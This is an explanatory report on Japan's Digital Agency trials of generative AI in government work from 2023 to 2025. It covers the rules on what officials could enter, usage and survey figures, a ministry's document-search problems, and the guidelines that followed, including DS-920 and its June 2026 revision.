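# Japan's Digital Agency trials of generative AI in government work, 2023–2025

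## Why did the Digital Agency test generative AI, and how were the trials set up?

The Digital Agency is the Japanese government body that leads the digitisation of national administration. It began work in September 2021 and had about 1,200 staff in 2025. The agency ran one trial of generative AI (software that produces text, images or other material on request) in fiscal 2023 (April 2023 to March 2024) and another in fiscal 2024 (April 2024 to March 2025). It wanted to learn whether generative AI helps civil servants do their jobs and what would get them to use it. The agency calls such a trial *gijutsu kenshō*, or technical verification.

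The Digital Agency's long-run motive is Japan's shrinking and ageing population, which leaves fewer people to staff public services. The Digital Agency (2025) has concluded that national and local government cannot maintain those services without actively using AI, but it wrote that after both trials, and its reasons at the time were more modest. In its summary of the first trial, *In fiscal 2023, we conducted a technology validation for the appropriate use*, the agency traced the work to a plan that the Cabinet approved in June 2022, several months before ChatGPT came out. Under that plan, it was studying how the public and private sectors should use AI, what the risks were, and what safeguards were needed.

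ChatGPT gave the study a specific tool to examine. In June 2023, the digital minister, Taro Kono, told Jiji Press that he expected generative AI to bring great benefit to ministries if they handled data carefully. He gave the example of an official entering the full text of a government white paper and getting back a summary or a set of slides (Arab News, *Generative AI use by govt staff has "big benefit"*, 2023).

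### The technology in brief

Both trials dealt mainly with text, and therefore with large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on large amounts of text that write text in response to an input, called a prompt. A prompt can be an ordinary request. In an example from Hiroshima Prefecture's short explainer, *About Generative AI*, the user asks for an explanation of the rules of baseball in about 300 characters, reads the answer, then asks for bullet points.

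In *Hands-on Session for Building ChatGPT into Your Work*, Naoya Osugi (2023) of the agency's Fact & Data Unit advised officials to treat an LLM as a black box and judge it by trying many kinds of input, since a small change in the prompt can alter the answer. Osugi placed tasks on a scale of how often a model gets them right, from never to nearly always, and warned that some of the impressive examples then in circulation were lucky results from tasks a model gets right only some of the time.

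The models had two other limits that mattered for office work in 2023. First, their knowledge stopped at September 2021, so they lacked information about newer laws, and they sometimes repeated errors that were common on the internet. Second, they could process only a limited amount of text at once. Models process text as fragments called tokens, and a Japanese sentence often has more tokens than characters. GPT-3.5, the cheaper of the two OpenAI models that Osugi discussed, could handle about 4,000 tokens of input and output together, which is too few for a long rulebook.

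Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) works around both problems by finding passages in chosen documents and giving them to the LLM to answer from. Osugi described the process without using the name. The model turns the user's question into search terms, an ordinary search system uses them to fetch material from a database, and software puts that material into a second prompt, which the model uses to write its answer. This makes the model's task something like a reading-comprehension exercise, so it will answer from the wrong passage if the search fetches one.

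### What officials could enter

Before officials could try generative AI at work, the government had to decide what information they could enter into it. An AI Strategy Team met for the first time on 24 April 2023, headed by Hideki Murai, a special adviser to the prime minister, with members from several ministries and the Digital Agency. According to the minutes of the AI Strategy Team (2023), members confirmed how the government's existing security rules applied to tools such as ChatGPT, and left the executive board of the Council for the Promotion of a Digital Society to turn the result into an agreement among ministries. Arab News (2023) reported the main rule the same day, which was that officials could not enter confidential information into chatbots.

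The executive board considered the agreement on 8 May 2023 and revised it on 15 September, both times in writing, according to the Digital Agency's records of the board's 8th and 10th meetings (both 2023). Both dates also appear in the preamble to the board's *Agreement on the Business Use of ChatGPT and Other Generative AI (Version 2.1)* (2025).

The agreement's rules depended on the kind of contract behind a service. The public version of ChatGPT was a cloud service open to anyone who accepted the standard terms. A ministry that signs up on such terms can seldom demand special security or special treatment of its data, so officials could not enter confidential information. They needed permission even to enter text that was not confidential. Each ministry had to decide in advance which kinds of work qualified, and an approving officer then judged each application by its purpose and its users.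 The rules were looser for individually negotiated contracts, which gave a ministry more control.

In the first months, ministries also had to report their planned use of generative AI to the AI Strategy Team. According to the June 2023 edition of the official *Q&A on the Agreement on the Business Use of ChatGPT and Other Generative AI*, a ministry had to report a service on standard terms before its staff began to use it, and an individually contracted service while still considering whether to use it. The report had to include the service and its provider, the purpose, the confidentiality of the information, the period, the users and the approving officer. Reports were due by noon each Friday, and the team considered them the following week. Ministries did not have to report noise cancellation in video-call software, even if it might technically involve generative AI, but they did have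 to report the chat function in Microsoft's Bing search engine.

The September revision lifted the reporting duty for uses that involved no confidential information and that the ministry had approved under its own rules. It also set rules for more sensitive material, based on the government's three confidentiality classes. Class 3 is the most sensitive information, class 2 is less sensitive information that is still not meant for release, and class 1 is everything else. In the agreement, "confidential" means classes 2 and 3.

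Under the revised agreement, officials could enter some class 2 information into an individually contracted service after a risk analysis and with the AI Strategy Team's consent. The agreement made no such exception for class 3 information. The ministry had to tell users that the service ran on generative AI, make clear who was responsible for any reuse of the output, and limit the first users to groups such as officials. It also had to assess the risks of the training data, likely prompts and outputs, log inputs and outputs, and give users a way to send feedback. The executive board's draft of the second version (2023) and version 2.1 word these conditions identically, except for the name of the body to which ministries report.

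What this meant at an official's desk is clearer from the October 2023 edition of the Q&A. Its examples of permissible class 2 work include:

- first drafts of papers due for later publication, such as white papers
- research, translation and draft proposals for international conferences held in public
- draft replies to questions from local government staff
- technical documents and help with developing and maintaining software.

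Entering even class 1 information in bulk could cause a leak, so ministries were to train their staff. People remained responsible for errors. For example, if an official wrote a report from an AI's output and a colleague relied on it, the official who wrote the report was responsible for its contents. Both editions of the Q&A are marked class 2 and "government staff only", but scans are public on a lawyer's website. Where the Q&A and the agreement overlap, the agreement is more authoritative.

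### The June 2023 session

The agency began teaching officials to experiment while these rules were still in their first version. On 26 June 2023, the Cabinet Bureau of Personnel Affairs held a workshop for central ministries in a Digital Agency meeting room. The Digital Agency's *Workshop on the Use of Generative AI to Promote Workplace Reform* (2023) records that the agency supplied lectures and technical help. Officials spent the morning in an ideathon, a session for collecting ideas. Osugi then led a hands-on session in which they used OpenAI's models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another.

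Osugi began by cautioning that nobody could know how valuable the morning's ideas were until someone had tested them properly. Osugi cited a book on A/B testing, the practice of giving different users different versions of a product and comparing the results. The book quotes a former Microsoft vice-president as saying that only a third of tested ideas improved the measure they were meant to improve. A director at the software company Slack advised teams to get used to throwing away 70% of their work. But the book also describes a simple change worth 100 million dollars a year that was delayed for months because it is so hard to estimate an idea's value in advance.

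These figures come from software firms, which can compare the behaviour of very large numbers of users. A ministry section drafting replies to local governments can't make that comparison, but Osugi's practical advice still applies reasonably well. He recommended building a rough version quickly, because there is nothing to test until it exists and, according to a closing slide, one API call teaches more than a hundred meetings. He also advised against treating the build as the end of the job.

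In live demonstrations, Osugi asked the model for the remainder when 2025 is divided by 7 and got a wrong answer, then added an instruction to think step by step and got the right one. The model gave ten suggestions when asked for as many as possible, but twenty when asked for twenty.

A more ambitious sample answered questions about the law on Japan's personal identification numbers. The official commentary on that law was far too long for a prompt, so the team had the model summarise it item by item, in one case cutting 508 characters to 204. Osugi acknowledged that summarising could leave out something important. The suggested remedy was to have the model write explanations, likely questions and quizzes on the law, and have a specialist check them for mistakes.

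The agency had also prepared a test environment for people who do not write software. It was a web page template that an official could adapt in a plain text editor, with a button for switching models and a display of each request's cost. The first trial's chat tool also let users choose a model. The test environment stored every input and output so that the agency could check for confidential information and, in the worst case, trace misuse to an individual.

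### Budget and contractor

Public documents only partly show who did the work and how much it cost. The Digital Agency's *Fiscal 2023 Administrative Project Review Sheet* (2023) lists a project called "generative AI verification environment" under that year's first supplementary budget. Its stated purpose was to help officials adopt generative AI smoothly, and so make administration more efficient and improve public services. The agency planned to select fields where early adoption was likely to have a large effect, run tests there and develop applications where necessary. It expected ten use cases. It also wanted more officials to use generative AI safely, but the indicator it chose for this goal was the number of seminars held, which does not measure how many officials use AI.

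The yen amounts on the sheet are blank. The agency planned to hire a private company through a competitive call for proposals, but the sheet doesn't name one, and the agency's summary of the first trial mentions a contractor's help desk without naming the contractor. This budget line probably did not pay for the first trial. The agency noted on the sheet that it was already procuring a secure environment where ministries could try several generative AI models, and that the new project would build on the results. That earlier procurement better fits the description of the first trial.

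In July 2023, Asia Business Daily's *Writing National Assembly Response with ChatGPT* cited a report in the Mainichi Shimbun, a national newspaper, that the agency was spending 300 million yen to use Microsoft's AI technology for a year, for tasks such as drafting parliamentary answers and meeting minutes. The timing suggests that this money may have been linked to the trial, but neither the budget sheet nor the trial summary connects them, so the figure can't reliably be quoted as the trial's cost.

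### The two trials

The Digital Agency's *In fiscal 2024, we conducted technical verification and environmental improvements* is the counterpart to its summary of the first trial. Between them they give this outline:

| | First trial (fiscal 2023) | Second trial (fiscal 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | December 2023 to March 2024 | From June 2024; usage counts run to February 2025 |
| Participants | Some staff of central ministries, including the Digital Agency, and of some local governments | Digital Agency staff |
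| Questions | How should officials use generative AI? Which services could it improve? How large is the likely gain? | How far does use spread with up-to-date AI and permission to enter class 2 information? How far with expert support? What gets in the way, and what would help? |
| Evidence | Questionnaire, reports on specific tasks, test cases | Counts of users, API requests and applications; survey of 117 users; progress of teams with expert support |

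The first trial had two parts. In one, the agency gave officials a web-based chat tool with a choice of several LLMs and looked at whether they could improve their own work with it. In the other, it took specific administrative tasks and examined how to use generative AI for each. The two parts produce different kinds of information, since a questionnaire shows how useful officials found the tool, while a test case (a set input with a reference answer or a criterion) lets someone check whether the output was right.

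Along with its report, the agency published a list of prompts that the contractor's help desk had posted during the trial and examples of tests in which the AI worked from a specific document. It processed the test data as little as possible, explaining that it was still considering how to make test cases and how far such testing should go.

By fiscal 2024 the agency had shifted its focus from what the tools could do to what leads people to use them. That year it held a separate ideathon and hackathon to find uses based on problems in administrative work, and the trial began in June. The trial's first question combined two changes, better AI and looser limits on what staff could enter, so a rise in use cannot be attributed to either one alone. Only some staff received expert support, which might have allowed a comparison with the rest, but the agency's summary reports progress only for the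 teams that received it. Neither summary mentions a group of officials who did the same work without AI.

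## What did the fiscal 2023 trial find about usefulness and accuracy?

The Digital Agency's PDF report on the first trial, last updated on 17 May 2024, contains the questionnaire results and a detailed account of each task tested. The agency also published ten lessons from the trial in three posts on its technology blog.

The agency's summary doesn't give the trial's main results or the ten lessons. It omits the names of the models, the number of users and questionnaire replies, the tasks, and any accuracy scores or time saved, and it lists the blog posts by title only. It also gives no estimate of the likely gain, although producing one was among the trial's aims.

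Other Japanese public bodies ran similar trials in 2023 and published some figures. These figures help show how far to trust a questionnaire or document test from that period, but they can't replace the agency's own results.

### The chat tool

Two prefectures had asked their staff about chat tools a few months before the agency's trial began. Chiba Prefecture ran its survey through its internal website from 9 to 31 August (*Results of an All-staff Questionnaire on the Use of Generative AI*, 2023). Of the 424 people who replied, 158 had used generative AI at work during the prefecture's trial period. Most of these had used ChatGPT (102 people) or Bing (92), and some had used more than one service.

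Of the 158 users, 106 (67%) felt that the tools had made their work at least somewhat more efficient, including 63 who chose "somewhat". Another 35 felt little or no gain, and 17 didn't know. The results varied widely by task. About 90% of those who used AI to write program code, including macros that automate office software, felt a gain. The share was about 70% for spreadsheet formulas and for summarising text, and about 40% for collecting examples of how others had handled something.

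Fukui Prefecture (2023) ran a smaller and more intensive trial, described in *Generative AI Task Force: Report on Trial Results*. Thirty staff volunteered, and they used the tool about 1,700 times between 14 June and 31 July. They could not enter personal or confidential information, and they had to check facts in the output. About 95% of them concluded that generative AI helps productivity. The prefecture reported that the tool saved 56 minutes per use for brainstorming and 51 minutes for first drafts, and the volunteers rated these uses 4.2 and 4.0 out of 5. As in Chiba, the tool helped only slightly with searching for information.

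A rough calculation suggests treating the reported time savings with some caution. The 1,700 uses come to about 57 per member, or a little under two per working day. If every use had saved as much time as a first draft did, the average member would have gained nearly an hour and a half each day. The true saving must have been smaller because some uses saved little time. The prefecture's figures also appear to rest on members' own estimates.

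Fukui's 95% and Chiba's 67% probably differ partly because of who answered. Fukui surveyed people who had applied to join a task force on generative AI, while Chiba's voluntary survey was open to all staff. Even Chiba's figure excludes people who never tried the tools. The 106 users who felt some gain were a quarter of all respondents, and staff with no interest in the subject may not have replied.

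The agency's questionnaire may have the same weakness, since the summary does not explain how the agency chose the officials who took part. The trial also lasted only four months, which is long enough to learn whether people like a tool but not whether they keep using it. It missed any work that comes up only between April and November. The rules on confidential information also limited what officials could try.

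The prefectures' agreement about information searches is more useful than either headline percentage because it contrasts with the general enthusiasm. It is also consistent with the limits officials knew the models had, such as knowledge that ended in 2021. But the cutoff can't fully explain the result in Chiba, where more than half of the users had tried Bing, which could search the web.

The agency's published prompt list gives another, partial view of the chat tool. The help desk chose which examples to share, and the agency describes the list as material for people who can already use an LLM. It is not a representative sample of what officials typed, so counting its entries would not show which tasks were most common.

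### The tests on specific tasks

Users may be pleased with a fluent answer that is wrong, so evidence on accuracy has to come from the second part of the trial, which tested the AI on specific tasks. The agency published a file of test data from one of these tests.

The Digital Agency left that file nearly unprocessed for use in later discussions of testing. This was sensible, because tidying the data would have hidden the awkward cases that need discussing. But the file is an extract from one task, so a score calculated from it would not measure the accuracy of the trial as a whole, let alone of generative AI in government work.

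The summary includes no worked example, but a question from another Japanese test shows the steps involved. For *Building a RAG Benchmark from Synthetic Documents about Non-existent Entities and Events*, Li, Ohagi and colleagues (2025) wrote documents about things that do not exist and asked models about them. One document describes a drone for carrying bags of rice that can lift up to 30 kg and withstand winds of 15 metres per second. The question is how many drones it takes to move 150 kg of rice in one go, and the reference answer is five.

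In retrieval-augmented generation, the software first extracts the document's text, then usually cuts it into segments and searches those. If a drone's name is in one segment and its load limit in another, a search for the name may miss the limit. Similarly, when an official paper has its date at the top and the relevant decision several pages later, the search may miss the date, and the model may present an old rule as the current one.

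Once the search has fetched the right segment, the model still has to use it correctly. Here it must pick out the 30 and divide. If it picked out the wind speed instead, it would answer ten, even though the passage contained everything it needed.

Grading the answers is another source of error. A program that requires an exact match with the reference answer would reject "five drones" if the reference were "5". A looser check might accept an answer with the right number but a false explanation. For many administrative questions, the reference answer is itself someone's interpretation of a rule, which can be wrong or out of date.

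A single score at the end of this process doesn't show which step failed. *J-RAGBench*, by Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, therefore tests the answering stage under conditions that do not depend on the search. If a model does well on this test but badly in the full system, the problem is probably in the search, and a better model won't help much.

A correct answer can also mislead if the model learned it in training. Li and colleagues give the example of asking where the company that makes the iPod has its head office. A test might supply an article about Apple, but the model probably already learned the answer and can reply "Cupertino" whether or not the search worked. They invented their documents to rule this out. Government tests can have the same problem when they use well-known laws, which were probably in the model's training data. A ministry's internal manuals are a fairer test. The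 agency does not explain in its summary whether its tests allowed for this.

Any scores from the trial would also reflect the models of early 2024. eWeek's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the agency was preparing to compare three Japanese models with Anthropic's Claude and Amazon Nova on its own AI system. A task that an early model failed may now be easy. There is less reason to worry that a task that worked in 2024 will now fail, but it would still need retesting after a change of model, because a prompt written for one model may not suit another.

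### The economy ministry's document search

The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry ran its own LLM trial in fiscal 2023. ABeam Consulting (2024), the consultancy that reported on the trial, listed nine problems in loading the ministry's files into Azure AI Search, a Microsoft service that can do the searching in a RAG system. These problems arose before any model had processed the files.

| Problem | Limit | Files affected | Response |
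|---|---|---|---|
| File too large | 16 MB on the Basic plan, 128 MB on Standard 1 | 0 (arose during testing) | Used the Standard 1 plan |
| Too much text | 64,000 characters on Basic, 4 million on Standard 1 | 2 | Used Standard 1 and left out files still over the limit |
| Too many images | 1,000 per document, counting each PDF page as one | 2 | Left the files out |
| File name too long | About 70 characters | 8 | Shortened the names by hand |
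| File protected or encrypted | Service cannot load it | 0 (arose during testing) | Left such files out |
| Loading run timed out | 2 hours per run | A considerable number | Loaded small batches, then changed a waiting-time setting |
| No text extracted from a PDF | None given | 10 | Took the text directly from storage |
| Garbled text from a PDF | None given | 5 | Read the files with the software library PyMuPDF |
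| Processing request timed out | 3 minutes 50 seconds per request | A considerable number | Split the files, then changed a waiting-time setting |

The table does not include the total number of files, so it gives no failure rate. The exact counts are small, and the team found a way around most of the problems. The problems still matter because a user may not notice them. If the search can't reach a document, the system can still write a plausible answer using passages from other documents. The official who asked could tell something was wrong only if they knew the missing document existed.

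The permanent exclusions also included very long documents, which officials would most like a machine to search, and encrypted documents, which may well include some of the most important. ABeam Consulting proposed operating rules for the following year to address several of the limits. These rules would shift part of the work to the staff who name, split and store the files.

Changing the search service would have solved some problems and created others. ABeam Consulting compared Azure AI Search with Amazon Kendra. Kendra accepted PDFs of more than 3,000 pages and handled the longest file name in the ministry's set, which had 96 characters. But it accepted only about 1.7 million characters per file, compared with 4 million on Azure's Standard 1 plan, and its normal size limit was 50 MB. Neither could load encrypted files. Building a searchable index of one section's documents took roughly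 40 minutes with Azure and 45 with Kendra.

The two services also differed in whether they recorded page numbers. Kendra recorded them only for PDFs, and Azure AI Search recorded them only with extra programming. Officials who remain responsible for errors need page numbers to check answers against their sources, since checking a claim against a 900-page file without one could take more time than the AI saved.

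The ministry continued the work in fiscal 2024. According to ABeam Consulting's *Fiscal 2024 Digital Platform Construction Project* (2025), the aim was to extend the ministry's LLM environment, test the additions with a prototype and prepare the result for staff use. The project also evaluated several LLMs.

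## What did the fiscal 2024 trial find about getting officials to use AI?

After testing what generative AI could do, the Digital Agency wanted its second trial to produce a systematic way of getting staff to use it. The agency also kept looking for uses, and in a March 2025 briefing it still listed that search among the year's technical work.

The trial looked at expert support, obstacles, and how far staff would adopt AI on their own if they had current models and could enter class 2 information (not meant for release, but below the most sensitive class).

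Since September 2023, the rules had allowed ministries to enter some class 2 information into generative AI tools, on strict conditions. But officials can't do much with that permission until they have a tool that meets the conditions. A lot of ordinary drafting involves class 2 information, so without a tool that accepts it, officials can't use AI for a good part of their daily work.

The AI also changed between the two trials. The Digital Agency says the first trial offered OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2.1, and Swallow, a Japanese model from the Tokyo Institute of Technology. In its summary of the second trial, the agency promises "the latest" generative AI but names no models.

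### How much staff used the tools

By February 2025, the Digital Agency had an average of 134 users a week, and the average number of API requests had reached 1,877. The agency has about 1,200 staff, so roughly 11% used the tools in an average week, a modest share for an organisation whose job is digital government.

The share who used the tools at some point must have been higher, since someone who uses AI once a fortnight is missing from half the weekly counts. For the same reason, the 134 can't be compared directly with the roughly 950 staff who, according to the Digital Agency, used its later in-house system, Gennai, between May and July 2025.

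The agency counts one API request each time the AI generates a piece of text or an image. An official who asks for a summary and then a shorter one makes two requests. An app that uses RAG might make two requests for a single question, one to generate the search terms and one to generate the answer. Requests can rise because officials find a tool useful, or because the first answer was poor and they had to try again.

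The agency doesn't say what period the average of 1,877 requests covers. Each user made about 14 requests a week if it is a weekly average, like the user figure, or about 70 in a five-day week if it is a daily one. The weekly reading seems more natural because the agency gives the two averages together, but it is safer to quote the number without a period.

The agency believes that events about using generative AI and the wider range of permitted information increased the numbers of users and requests. That is plausible, but the published figures can't confirm it. The agency's summary contains no count from June 2024, when the trial began, so the size of the rise is unknown. Staff also had eight months to hear from colleagues what the tools were good for, which could have raised use without any change in the rules. The agency could have separated these causes by opening class 2 information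 to some divisions a few months before others and comparing their use.

### Apps and expert support

The trial also produced 85 generative AI apps. The agency defines a generative AI app as any application that uses generative AI to produce text, images or sound automatically, so even a web page with a stored prompt and a box for the user's text would qualify. Such a page would spare colleagues from working out the prompt themselves.

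Of the 117 users the agency surveyed, 12 (10%) had built an app for their own use, and eight of those had shared theirs with their team. The share of app builders among all staff was probably lower than 10%, since everyone surveyed already used the tools. The eight shared apps may still matter more than their number suggests, because they could reach people who would never use a chat tool themselves. The agency does not report how many colleagues used them.

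It is also unclear who built the 85 apps. The 12 builders in the survey would have had to make about seven each to account for them all. People outside the survey may have built most of them, or a few enthusiasts may have built many, which would mean the skill had not spread far. The total is cumulative, so it may include apps their makers soon abandoned.

Experts worked alongside some staff, and 70% of the teams that received this support had started using AI or had scheduled its use. The agency doesn't report how many teams received the support, or how many of the 70% had already started using AI.

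The 70% is a share of teams, while the 11% is the share of staff who used the tools in an average week, so the gap between them is not a reliable measure of how much expert support helped. A team might qualify because of one keen member. The teams had also volunteered for help, which means they probably had a task in mind and a manager willing to give it time, so some would have gone ahead anyway. With more applicants than places, the agency could have drawn lots and compared the teams that got an expert with those that had to wait, but it reports no such comparison.

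All of these results measure use. The agency does not report any tests of accuracy or whether AI saved time. A team would still count as a success if it had AI write every first draft but spent longer correcting the drafts than it would have spent writing them.

### Obstacles and remedies

The Digital Agency found that some staff saw no need for generative AI, some lacked the resources to start using it, and some lacked the knowledge or the functions to use it well. It did not report how common each obstacle was.

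It proposed four remedies:

- an environment that can handle class 2 information
- AI tools with the necessary conditions and functions
- more and better training material
- a system of expert support.

The agency did not say which remedy addresses which obstacle, but some of the links are fairly clear. Training material should help people who don't know how to use the tools, and better tools should supply the missing functions. Experts can do part of the work for a team that is short of time, although the team still has to find time to explain its work to them.

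Some officials' feeling that they don't need AI is harder to address. Access to class 2 information would help those who ignored AI because they couldn't use it on their real work, but it would do little for those who are content with how they work now. They may be right, since some jobs gain little from generating text with AI.

### The ideathon and hackathons

Another way to make officials feel a need for AI is to build them an app for a problem of their own and let them watch it work. The agency tried this at an event on 7 November 2024. According to the Digital Agency's *Report on AI Ideathon and Hackathons*, AI engineers knew how quickly they could build apps for administrative work, but too few officials did, and the event was meant to show them. About 40 people from outside the agency took part alongside its staff. They included AI engineers from the Tokyo Metropolitan Government,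 GovTech Tokyo (a foundation set up by the metropolitan government), Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and ELYZA, a Japanese AI company.

At this hackathon, officials took their problems to a consultation desk, whereas participants in an ordinary hackathon build their own ideas. The desk's staff worked out what an app would have to do, sketched a simple design and passed it to a development team. The developers did not know the problems in advance and could take on several. They had prepared general-purpose patterns, which they adapted to each request with the official who had brought it. There was no final ranking. Six commentators, including the digital minister, Masaaki Taira, watched and discussed some of the results.

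The teams built 38 prototypes in five hours. The Digital Agency concluded that the event had closed the gap in awareness, because officials could try a working app on the same day they described the problem. But the agency reports no survey of their views before and after the event. The officials also came with a task they already wanted to improve, so the group probably did not include those who saw no need for AI.

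The prototypes are better evidence of how little work a rough first version can take, a point Osugi had made to officials in 2023. Keeping an app in service takes more work. The agency acknowledged it still needed a way to improve the prototypes so that people could use them after the event. Four months later, it still described turning the event's ideas and techniques into real services as the next task.

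At the second event, an ideathon on 9 January 2025 at the city hall of Uwajima, in western Japan, participants discussed how AI could help a shrinking municipal workforce with evidence-based policy and work at public counters. They judged the ideas technically feasible, and the next steps were to build prototypes and sort out problems with the rules. The third event, the Digital Agency's *laws and regulations x Digital Hackathon*, ran from 5 February to 6 March and ended with demonstration videos of 28 entries. The ideas included an editor in which people and AI agents draft legal documents together. The agency hoped to use some of the results in its own systems for preparing laws.

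### The economy ministry's second trial

The economy ministry's fiscal 2024 trial showed which functions officials chose to try. The ministry already had a chat tool for all its roughly 8,000 staff. According to ABeam Consulting, the trial added a separate system with a choice of LLMs, transcription of recordings, text recognition for scanned documents, and data analysis. This system accepted only class 1 information and showed a warning just before each upload.

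The plan was for about 100 staff to test the system, but only 38 took part. In early 2025 they reported whether they had been able to test each function on the task the ministry had in mind:

| Task | Tested as planned | Could not test as planned | Did not use the function | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing minutes from a recording | 22 | 0 | 12 | 34 |
| Translating an English-language meeting | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |
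| Searching old scanned documents when drafting a law | 3 | 1 | 25 | 29 |
| Analysing data | 2 | 0 | 24 | 26 |
| Developing ideas with several LLMs | 5 | 1 | 25 | 31 |

Only the minutes function attracted most of the people asked about it. Nearly every office has to write minutes and few people enjoy it, so the need was obvious. The other functions may have attracted fewer people because the test period was short. For example, an official with no English-language meeting in those weeks had no reason to try the translation function.

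At least 18 of the 22 people who tested the minutes function agreed that it had made their work more efficient, and at least 18 agreed that it had improved quality. ABeam Consulting concluded that transcription and the choice of LLMs had scored better than the other functions, but the evidence for the choice of LLMs comes from at most five people, too few to support a ranking.

The ministry's published results include direct checks of what the AI produced, unlike the Digital Agency's for that year. ABeam Consulting gave six models the same 12 tasks: translating six texts, extracting the main points from three sets of minutes, and writing three Excel macros. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was quick and consistent at writing macros that ran. Gemini 1.5 Pro picked out about the right number of points from the minutes, while GPT-4o tended to list too many. Each model attempted each task only once, so a second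 run might have changed how the models ranked.

The accuracy of text recognition depended heavily on the model. Before building the function, ABeam Consulting compared two models on three public documents, including a handwritten file from 1947. Gemini 1.5 Flash read the characters very accurately, but GPT-4o misread too many to be useful in practice. An official who had tried only GPT-4o could reasonably have concluded that AI was no help with old records.

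In February 2025 the ministry also held a 45-minute online course for staff who seldom used its main chat tool, covering the basic functions, ready-made prompts and how to fit AI into their own work. The Digital Agency's remedies included training material too, but training can't add functions that a tool lacks. Over two years of surveys and interviews, the ministry had collected 88 needs and problems from its staff. About 42% concerned gathering information, more than any other kind of work, and the ministry's tools did not yet address about 86% of those. Staff didn't know where to look, got too many results to read, and couldn't tell whether what they had found was accurate or complete. Chiba and Fukui had also found AI weakest at gathering information in 2023.

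## What rules and systems followed the trials?

On 29 May 2024, twelve days after it last updated its report on the first trial, the Digital Agency published the alpha version of a guidebook on the risks of text-generating AI. The guidebook sorts risks by the type of service and by what officials use it for, and it offers points of caution instead of a checklist. The same model can be harmless when officials use it for drafting within one section and risky when it answers the public as a chatbot, so a single checklist would be too strict for the first use and too lax for the second.

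Binding rules came a year later, on 27 May 2025, when the executive board of the Council for the Promotion of a Digital Society adopted DS-920, the government's guideline on procuring and using generative AI. The Digital Agency states in the first edition that DS-920 incorporates and replaces version 2.1 of the 2023 agreement on ChatGPT. DS-920 kept the earlier limits on services that anyone can join on standard terms.

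There is much less evidence linking the guideline to the trials. One sentence of the introduction cites the agency's hackathons and "various" verification projects as a sign that government use of AI was moving forward, but it gives no findings from either trial and traces no rule to them. The introduction doesn't mention the alpha guidebook either. A later table of expected benefits includes drafting emails, summarising minutes and translating, which are familiar tasks from this period, but it gives no measurements or sources. The trials may well have shaped the guideline, since the same agency was involved in both, but the text doesn't show how.

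### Who decides what is risky

Under DS-920, each ministry appoints a Chief AI Officer, normally its chief digital officer or that person's deputy. This official must both promote AI use and manage its risks. Combining the two jobs avoids a risk office that only rejects projects, but it also means that the person who decides whether a project is high-risk is expected to get more projects started.

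The officer makes that decision with the help of a short screening sheet. The questions changed when the executive board revised the guideline in June 2026:

| Question | May 2025 edition | June 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Could a fault in the output have serious effects, for example on people's rights, safety or property? | Yes | Yes, with serious effects on a company's business added |
| Who will use the system? | The public, several ministries or one ministry | The same, plus outside users who can judge the output themselves |
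| Does the system handle class 2 or personal information, and does it store or learn from it? | Yes | Dropped |
| Will someone judge the output before acting on it? | Yes | Yes |

The revision history gives no detailed reason for dropping the question about information. A likely reason is that so much ordinary government work involves class 2 information that the question no longer separated risky projects from safe ones. The same revision still addressed the concern about information by adding provisions on access rights and logs.

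Two examples from the Digital Agency's revised edition show how the screening works. A system that writes and sends email replies with no human check is high-risk, even if only one ministry uses it and the subject is harmless. A service that matches registered users with public programmes and leads them to the right page is low-risk, because users can judge the result themselves.

When a project looks high-risk, the ministry reports the project's purpose and safeguards to the Advanced AI Utilization Advisory Board, a group of specialists that can include outsiders and officials. The board assesses the project and advises on reducing the risk, but its listed tasks do not include approving or blocking projects. The Chief AI Officer makes the final decision on the risk level, although the board can ask for a report on a project that a ministry has rated low-risk. Ministries also send the board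 a list of their AI systems about once a quarter and report "risk cases", such as discriminatory output or a false answer that harmed someone.

The board first met on 18 September 2025, according to the Digital Agency's *First Meeting of the Advanced AI Utilization Advisory Board*. At its second meeting, in January 2026, the agency briefed it on Gennai, the agency's in-house AI system. This is a little awkward, because the agency provides the board's secretariat and also runs a system the board is supposed to monitor. The government's AI Safety Institute also takes part, which may help.

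### The June 2026 revision

The executive board adopted the revision on 12 June 2026. Ministries had to settle the measures required of their Chief AI Officers by 30 June, and the wider scope of the governance rules applied from 1 July. The rest of the revision took effect on 1 September.

The first edition covered only text generation. The revised edition also covers speech input and image and speech output. It applies the rules on oversight and risk cases to AI agents, which pursue a goal with some autonomy, but sets few detailed requirements for them. The main exception is for systems that let officials build their own agents. For these, a ministry must either restrict agents that act on output nobody has judged or require officials to report such agents before using them.

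The most important provisions on accuracy are about testing. Before a system goes live, the officials planning it must write test scenarios and check that the output is as good as they need. They or their colleagues must check again before users receive a major new version of the model. An attached procurement checklist suggests ways for suppliers to show that a system is reliable, such as checking whether its answers stay consistent when they repeat a question several times, reword it, or add typing errors. Suppliers must also let users see the basis for an answer as far as is technically reasonable.

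Testing was still an open question for the agency in 2024. By 2026 it was a routine duty, but with no required minimum score. A contract checklist attached to the guideline warns that suppliers often can't guarantee accuracy above a set percentage, because accuracy depends partly on the underlying model. It recommends contracting for help with improvement in such cases. A ministry can therefore follow the guideline in full without ever publishing how often its system is right.

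Under the template for ministries' own rules, officials make the final check themselves. They must verify facts as thoroughly as the risk requires, and not use output they are unsure about. Chat records can also become official documents once staff share them within the organisation.

### Gennai inside the Digital Agency

In May 2025, the Digital Agency opened Gennai to all its staff, only three months after it stopped counting use in the second trial. Gennai provides better tools and an environment for class 2 information, two of the remedies the agency had drawn from that trial. However, the agency's August 2025 account of Gennai presents it as part of a policy called Government AI and does not describe it as a result of the trial.

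Roughly 950 staff tried Gennai in its first three months and used it more than 65,000 times. It averaged about 350 users a week, or 29% of staff, compared with 134 a week in the trial by February 2025. The two counts may not cover the same tools, but that difference probably doesn't explain the whole rise.

The agency concluded that regular use had taken hold. The number of weekly users broadly supports this, since it stayed between 329 and 385 until the week of 28 July, when it dropped to 292. The number of uses supports it less well, falling from a peak of 6,907 in the week of 26 May, about 20 per user, to 4,637 in the week of 14 July, about 12 per user. The agency listed possible reasons for the changes in the figures, including staff transfers, the parliamentary calendar, changes to the screens and users' growing skill. The fall isn't necessarily a bad sign, because people who have learned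 to write good prompts need fewer attempts.

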